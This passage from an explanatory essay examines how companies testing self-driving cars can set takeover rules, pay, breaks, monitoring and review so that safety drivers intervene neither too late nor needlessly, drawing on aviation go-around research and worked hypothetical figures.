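A rule based on departures from the plan is easier to check. The company could set checkpoints before the drive, such as the place where a careful driver would start braking for a particular junction. If the car passes that place without slowing, the driver must take over, even if the car has handled the junction well before. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the checkpoints, and the driver has to know what the car should be doing at each one.

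The two rules work better together. The driver must take over at a missed checkpoint and may take over at any other time without having to justify it. The compulsory rule protects against trusting the system too much, and the optional one covers situations the checkpoints didn't anticipate. Reviewers can also look for missed checkpoints in the recordings, but they can't check a driver's feeling that something was wrong that way.

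The British code recommends that companies publish a short version of their safety case. If that version included the takeover rule, people who live near a test route could find out whether drivers may wait for a near miss before taking over.

### Why do pilots ignore a similar rule?

Airlines have long required a landing aircraft to be "stable" by a set height, meaning that its speed, rate of descent, path and configuration are within limits. If it isn't, the pilots must go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again.

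Pilots rarely abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those. In 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are unstable and pilots go around in about 120 of them.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the main reason pilots don't follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. In a survey of 2,340 pilots, between 3% and 7% of each group said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while between 43% and 50% said it reprimanded them for flying unstable approaches.

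Unstable approaches had seemed more dangerous to pilots when they went around than when they continued. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had done both in the past five years to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach that they had continued. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the instability was, the ratings were 4.20 for go-arounds and 2.36 for continued approaches. Some of the go-arounds probably were more dangerous, since they more often involved wind shear or poor visibility. But pilots also told the researchers that the criteria weren't realistic, and pilots will stop respecting a rule that often requires action when nothing seems wrong.

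The survey doesn't directly measure whether no-blame policies changed anything, because it compares pilots at one time instead of airlines before and after a policy. It shows that compliance can stay very low even when few pilots report reprimands. A couple of airlines reported compliance near 100%, so pilots can follow the rule, but these reports were off the record and are hard to learn from.

Unstable approaches were still a problem five years later. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association IATA, listed them as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. IATA still recommended promoting non-punitive policies, mainly so that crews would report more. Its accident figures combine airlines with and without such policies, so they don't show whether the policies work.

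Blajev and Curtis's most useful recommendation for a test programme is that managers follow up, without punishment, every unstable approach that ends in a landing. With cars, managers would ask drivers about the times they let the car continue after it missed a checkpoint, as well as about their takeovers. Blajev and Curtis also think that automatic alerts could be the best single way to improve pilots' decisions. A car could similarly sound a chime when it misses a checkpoint, at least where its software can detect the miss.

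A pilot's go-around is an imperfect comparison for a test driver's takeover. A go-around takes several minutes and burns fuel with passengers aboard, while a test driver can usually hand control back within seconds, so drivers should be more willing to intervene than pilots. But pilots on approach are busy and expect to make a decision, whereas a test driver may have had nothing to decide for hours.

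### How can a company protect drivers from rebuke?

In the invented example, removing the fear of a rebuke lowered the takeover threshold from 1 in 79 to 1 in 1,600. No other change in working conditions has nearly as large an effect, provided that drivers do fear a rebuke, as some on Tesla's Project Rodeo did. Protection from rebukes could therefore matter more on the road than it has in aviation, where few pilots report being reprimanded.

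An informal assurance is the easiest protection to give and also the easiest to lose. On February 7, 2018, less than six weeks before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving group sent managers an email headed "A Reminder on Fatigue". According to the NTSB, it reminded them that operators who felt too tired to work should go home if necessary and would not be disciplined. Uber had no fatigue policy at the time. Such a promise protects operators only if their managers pass it on and keep it.

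AVSC advises companies to encourage test staff to record and openly share concerns about the system's safety. This is good advice, but a driver can feel free to criticise the software and still worry about braking too early. A stronger policy would state in writing that no decision to take over can count against a driver in discipline, pay, promotion or shift assignments.

Trainers would still need to discuss how the driver handled the car. If a driver takes over for a doubtful hazard and clips a curb, the company should record a need for steering practice rather than "negligence", Uber's category for hitting a curb. The protection shouldn't cover reckless driving after the takeover or phone use.

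A written policy can still fail through small signals, such as a trainer praising late braking. To check for this, a company could survey its drivers anonymously, asking them, as the pilots were asked, whether the company reprimands people for acting and whether it reprimands them for failing to act. If 30% of drivers said it reprimands people for acting, the written policy wouldn't be working.

### What should pay and promotion reward?

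Pay should not depend on the number of takeovers, because any such payment pushes drivers to take over either more or less often, whatever is happening on the road. For example, suppose a hypothetical driver bears a twentieth of the loss from a crash, and each takeover costs the driver 20. A bonus that shrank by 5 with every takeover would raise the expected crash loss at which the driver takes over by a quarter, from 400 to 500.

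Paying for takeovers wouldn't work either. A payment of 19 per takeover would lower the same driver's threshold to that of someone who counts the whole loss. A payment of 25 would lower it to zero, and the driver would then gain by taking over for the slightest reason. No company knows these costs precisely enough to set the payment at 19 rather than 25.

Bonuses for mileage have a similar but less direct effect if only automated miles count. Hourly pay avoids the problem. To reward good work, the company could use the quality of drivers' reports and their performance in staged failures, where the examiners know when a takeover was needed. Drivers could still learn to do well in the tests and relax on the road, so these scores shouldn't decide much of their income.

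Promotion is harder to keep neutral, because managers promote people they consider good at the job and may see rarely interrupting a test as a sign of skill. An outside qualification might help a little. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) lets drivers prove their skills to independent examiners and gives test facilities a credential to look for when hiring. Certified drivers may feel less dependent on one manager's opinion. But the examination only shows what drivers can do when they know they are being watched, so it is a poor guide to how they behave during an uneventful shift with nobody watching.

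### How long should drivers work, and with whom?

AVSC recommends a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. The breaks add about an eighth to the time a company must pay for. US law counts short breaks as working time, so hourly drivers shouldn't lose money by resting.

AVSC refers companies to federal limits on total hours in other jobs. These allow pilots eight or nine hours of flying, air traffic controllers ten hours of work, cargo truck drivers 11 hours of driving, and railway staff 12 hours. AVSC acknowledges that no definitive research exists on limits for test drivers. The British code also suggests limits but doesn't give a number.

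A time limit based on the rules for truck drivers is probably too long for people supervising automated driving, because driving a truck gives people something to do. Even two hours is four times as long as Bainbridge says people can watch effectively. Two people could swap places every half hour, but they would have to stop the car 15 times in an eight-hour shift.

Breaks also serve mainly to reduce fatigue. Uber recommended a break of up to 20 minutes after every two and a half hours, which is close to AVSC's advice. In the Tempe crash, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the NTSB found that fatigue was not a factor. A tighter break schedule would not have helped, because the driver was rested but looking at a phone.

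A second person in the car could have made a difference, as Uber accepted when it put one back. AVSC recommends at least two people during early testing, with a clear division of work and freedom for either to speak up. In the same guidance, it warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as the system improves and failures become rarer. Because the two-person recommendation is for early testing, a company that follows it could remove the second person just as the first finds it hardest to concentrate.

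A driver and a passenger who both watch the car will still miss some failures. If each misses one in ten and their lapses are unrelated, both miss only one in 100. But their lapses may coincide if they have both watched the same car succeed for months. If the passenger notices only half of what the driver misses, both miss one in 20. Warning the driver also takes time.

Some indirect evidence from aviation supports having a colleague who speaks up. In the pilot survey, 56% of those who recalled a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to start one, compared with 13% of those who had continued to land. Part of the difference may be because the danger was more obvious in the go-around cases, but it fits the idea that people act sooner when someone tells them to.

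### Should attention monitoring lead to coaching or discipline?

AVSC recommends monitoring drivers' alertness, eyes, head position and hands, ideally with live warnings. If the equipment can't give them, the company should review the recordings periodically. AVSC also recommends using proven monitoring equipment instead of testing it on the road along with the car. The British code recommends a process for recording distraction, particularly just before control passes between the driver and the system.

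Neither document settles what a manager should do with the results. Discipline is appropriate for a clear choice, such as playing a video. It is less appropriate for wandering attention, because most people's attention wanders during a monotonous task and the threat of discipline won't prevent that for eight hours. Discipline also encourages drivers to learn how to pass the camera's checks, much as Tesla owners learned to pass those of the steering wheel sensor.

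A trainer might also use the same recordings for coaching, for example by showing a driver that their glances away get longer after the first hour and moving their break forward. AVSC suggests frequent, unannounced exercises that teach drivers to notice when their attention is slipping. This seems sensible, but AVSC presents it as good practice, not as a trial result. Coaching would be a weak response to someone who repeatedly ignores the phone ban.

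The evidence is strongest for live alerts, but it comes from private drivers. They reacted faster to escalating warnings but also learned how long they could ignore the early ones. Test drivers need stricter settings. The camera in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator study allowed glances away from the road of up to five seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 330 feet.

Even a perfect camera can't show whether a driver who is looking at a pedestrian plans to brake, so it can't replace the takeover rule or the reviews.

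### Who should review takeovers?

Drivers learn what the company really wants from the person who reviews their takeovers. If that person is an engineer who needs recordings of complete failures, drivers will learn to wait before taking over. A fleet manager with a mileage target may also teach them to wait.

AVSC recommends that companies document every unplanned intervention and its outcome, and that a separate team review any new kind of situation that a crew flags. BSI's PAS 1884 covers the responsibilities of the company and the driver. It excludes the role of the test engineer, whether in the car or elsewhere, even though test engineers have a strong interest in how long the system keeps driving.

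According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving group had a technical team for system safety but no separate division or manager for operational safety when its car hit Elaine Herzberg. Uber created an independent safety department afterwards. The reason for the change is easy to understand, but nobody has compared drivers under the two arrangements.

A company could give engineers the recording without the driver's name. Trainers could see the name and discuss car control with the driver, but only the safety team could raise a concern about the timing of a takeover. The head of that team should report to the chief executive or the board, because a head of testing with a launch date to meet has a reason to discourage interruptions.

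An independent safety team can still be biased. It takes the blame for crashes but loses nothing when a test produces no useful data, so it may approve of every takeover. It should therefore have to report both unnecessary takeovers and missed ones.

### How can a programme measure both errors?

Takeover logs include unneeded takeovers but not missed ones, so a company has to look for those separately. It can review recordings of uninterrupted driving and stage failures where it knows whether the supervisor should take over.

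A review should draw a random sample of takeovers and use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without them. If managers chose the sample, it would contain too many dramatic cases. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", so that they don't have to give a confident verdict based on a weak simulation.

To review driving without takeovers, the company needs to define in advance what counts as a risky moment, which might include hard braking, a close pass or another motorist's swerve. Reviewers then watch each recording only up to the point of decision, so that a lucky outcome doesn't influence them. If the company mixes in recordings of the moments just before real takeovers, reviewers can't guess what the driver did.

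Suppose a fleet has 2,000 takeovers in a month. Reviewers sample 200 and judge that 150 were unneeded. The fleet also has 20,000 risky moments without a takeover, and in a sample of 1,000 reviewers find ten that needed one. (All these numbers are invented.)

Scaling up to the whole month gives 500 needed takeovers and 200 missed ones, so drivers caught only 71% of the situations that needed a takeover. The gap between the 75% and 1% error rates doesn't show that the drivers' main problem is taking over too often, because the two percentages apply to very different totals.

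Now suppose managers launch a campaign against unneeded takeovers, while the software and the roads stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the month | 2,000 | 600 |
| Unneeded, in a sample of 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Risky moments without a takeover | 20,000 | 21,400 |
| Needed a takeover, in a sample of 1,000 | 10 | 19 |
| Needed takeovers made, whole month | 500 | 300 |
| Needed takeovers missed, whole month | 200 | About 400 |
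| Share of needed takeovers made | 71% | About 43% |

The drivers now miss twice as many needed takeovers, but a manager who looks only at the takeovers that happened won't see this. The manager will see fewer interruptions and conclude that the drivers' judgement has improved, because half of their takeovers are now needed instead of a quarter.

In the earlier threshold example, each unneeded takeover costs 120, including the small chance that it causes a crash, so avoiding 1,200 of them saves 144,000. Suppose one in 100 missed situations would end in a crash costing 1,000,000, and takeovers would prevent eight in ten of those crashes. The 200 extra misses would then cost about 1.6 million, or about 11 times the saving.

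Only 18 extra misses would cancel the saving. That is less than one more in a sample of 1,000, far too small a change to notice. Finding ten misses in the original sample of 1,000 puts the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence, or roughly 100 to 370 misses in the month. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, two samples of 1,000 would show a statistically significant increase less than half the time. The company would need samples of about 2,300 each to detect that increase four times out of five.

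A company shouldn't try to reduce unneeded takeovers unless it can look for missed ones on a much larger scale. Records kept under the Department for Transport's 2023 code would provide some of the data needed. The code recommends recording the car's controls, its sensor data on other road users and the time of each intervention, at least ten times a second throughout the drive.

Sampling can also overlook risky moments, because software usually helps to select them. If the software didn't recognise a pedestrian, it may not flag the moment as risky. A company can add random stretches of apparently quiet driving, but it needs a great many to learn much. Finding no misses in 1,000 random minutes would still be compatible with as many as 300 misses per 100,000 minutes.

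Staged failures fill part of this gap. AVSC recommends introducing faults during training on closed courses, and says companies should never do so on public roads. Driving simulators can cover cases that might injure someone. The company knows exactly when a staged failure began, so it can measure both whether the driver acted and how much time they had left.

Drivers expect trouble on a test track, so a fair test would need a long, uneventful drive with one unannounced failure, as in Volvo's experiment, and some drives with no failure. Such tests are expensive, and one result is weak evidence about an individual driver. If 50 drivers each faced one failure and five missed it, the fleet's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the programme has a problem, but no driver should lose their job over a single miss.

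Practice with failures may be worth the money even without the measurement, as Nkusi and colleagues' simulator results suggest.

### When would more takeovers make testing worse?

Encouraging every takeover also has drawbacks. The first is that takeovers can themselves cause crashes. In the "before" column, drivers let 20,000 risky moments pass. If one takeover in 10,000 causes a crash, taking over in all of them would have caused two crashes and prevented 1.6, so the drivers were right to let most of them pass.

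The result depends on drivers being reasonably good at choosing when to take over. In the "after" column, they miss so many needed takeovers that taking over every time would prevent about three crashes and cause about two. A rule of always taking over can therefore reduce crashes, but only if drivers' judgement is poor.

Airlines have the same problem. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If pilots obeyed the rule every time, 100,000 approaches would produce 4,000 go-arounds instead of 120, and about 400 would be potentially hazardous instead of 12. Those outcomes are far less serious than a crash, and many of the extra go-arounds would prevent bad landings. Blajev and Curtis want much better compliance, but they also concluded that parts of the existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when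 the risk is very low. They proposed new criteria, to be tested in a trial before adoption.

For cars, how drivers take over matters at least as much as how often they do. Waymo's driver in Mountain View hit a motorcyclist after changing lanes rather than braking. Companies can reduce this risk by training drivers to slow down in their lane by default and to check beside and behind the car before steering. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, which saves time but doesn't help them choose between the two.

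Constant takeovers can leave a test without the evidence it was meant to produce. If drivers always take over during a difficult left turn, the company can't observe whether the car would have finished it. Yet Waymo's cars disengaged often in Phoenix, and the company still learned enough to remove the driver. Less evidence is also lost if drivers hand control back promptly and the company keeps a list of unfinished manoeuvres to repeat on a closed course.

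The hardest problem to measure is that drivers might stop judging whether each takeover is needed. Someone who takes over at every junction no longer has to judge whether the car has detected a cyclist, and may lose the habit of checking. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, people under time pressure tended to choose caution regardless of the system's advice. Engineers would also learn little about which junctions are difficult from logs full of takeovers made out of habit.

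No study has followed test drivers long enough to show whether this happens, but a programme that measures both unneeded and missed takeovers could detect it. If unneeded takeovers rise while drivers still make the same share of the needed ones, the extra caution adds no protection. The company could then show drivers recordings of both kinds of mistake and ask where they would have acted, without setting a quota for either.
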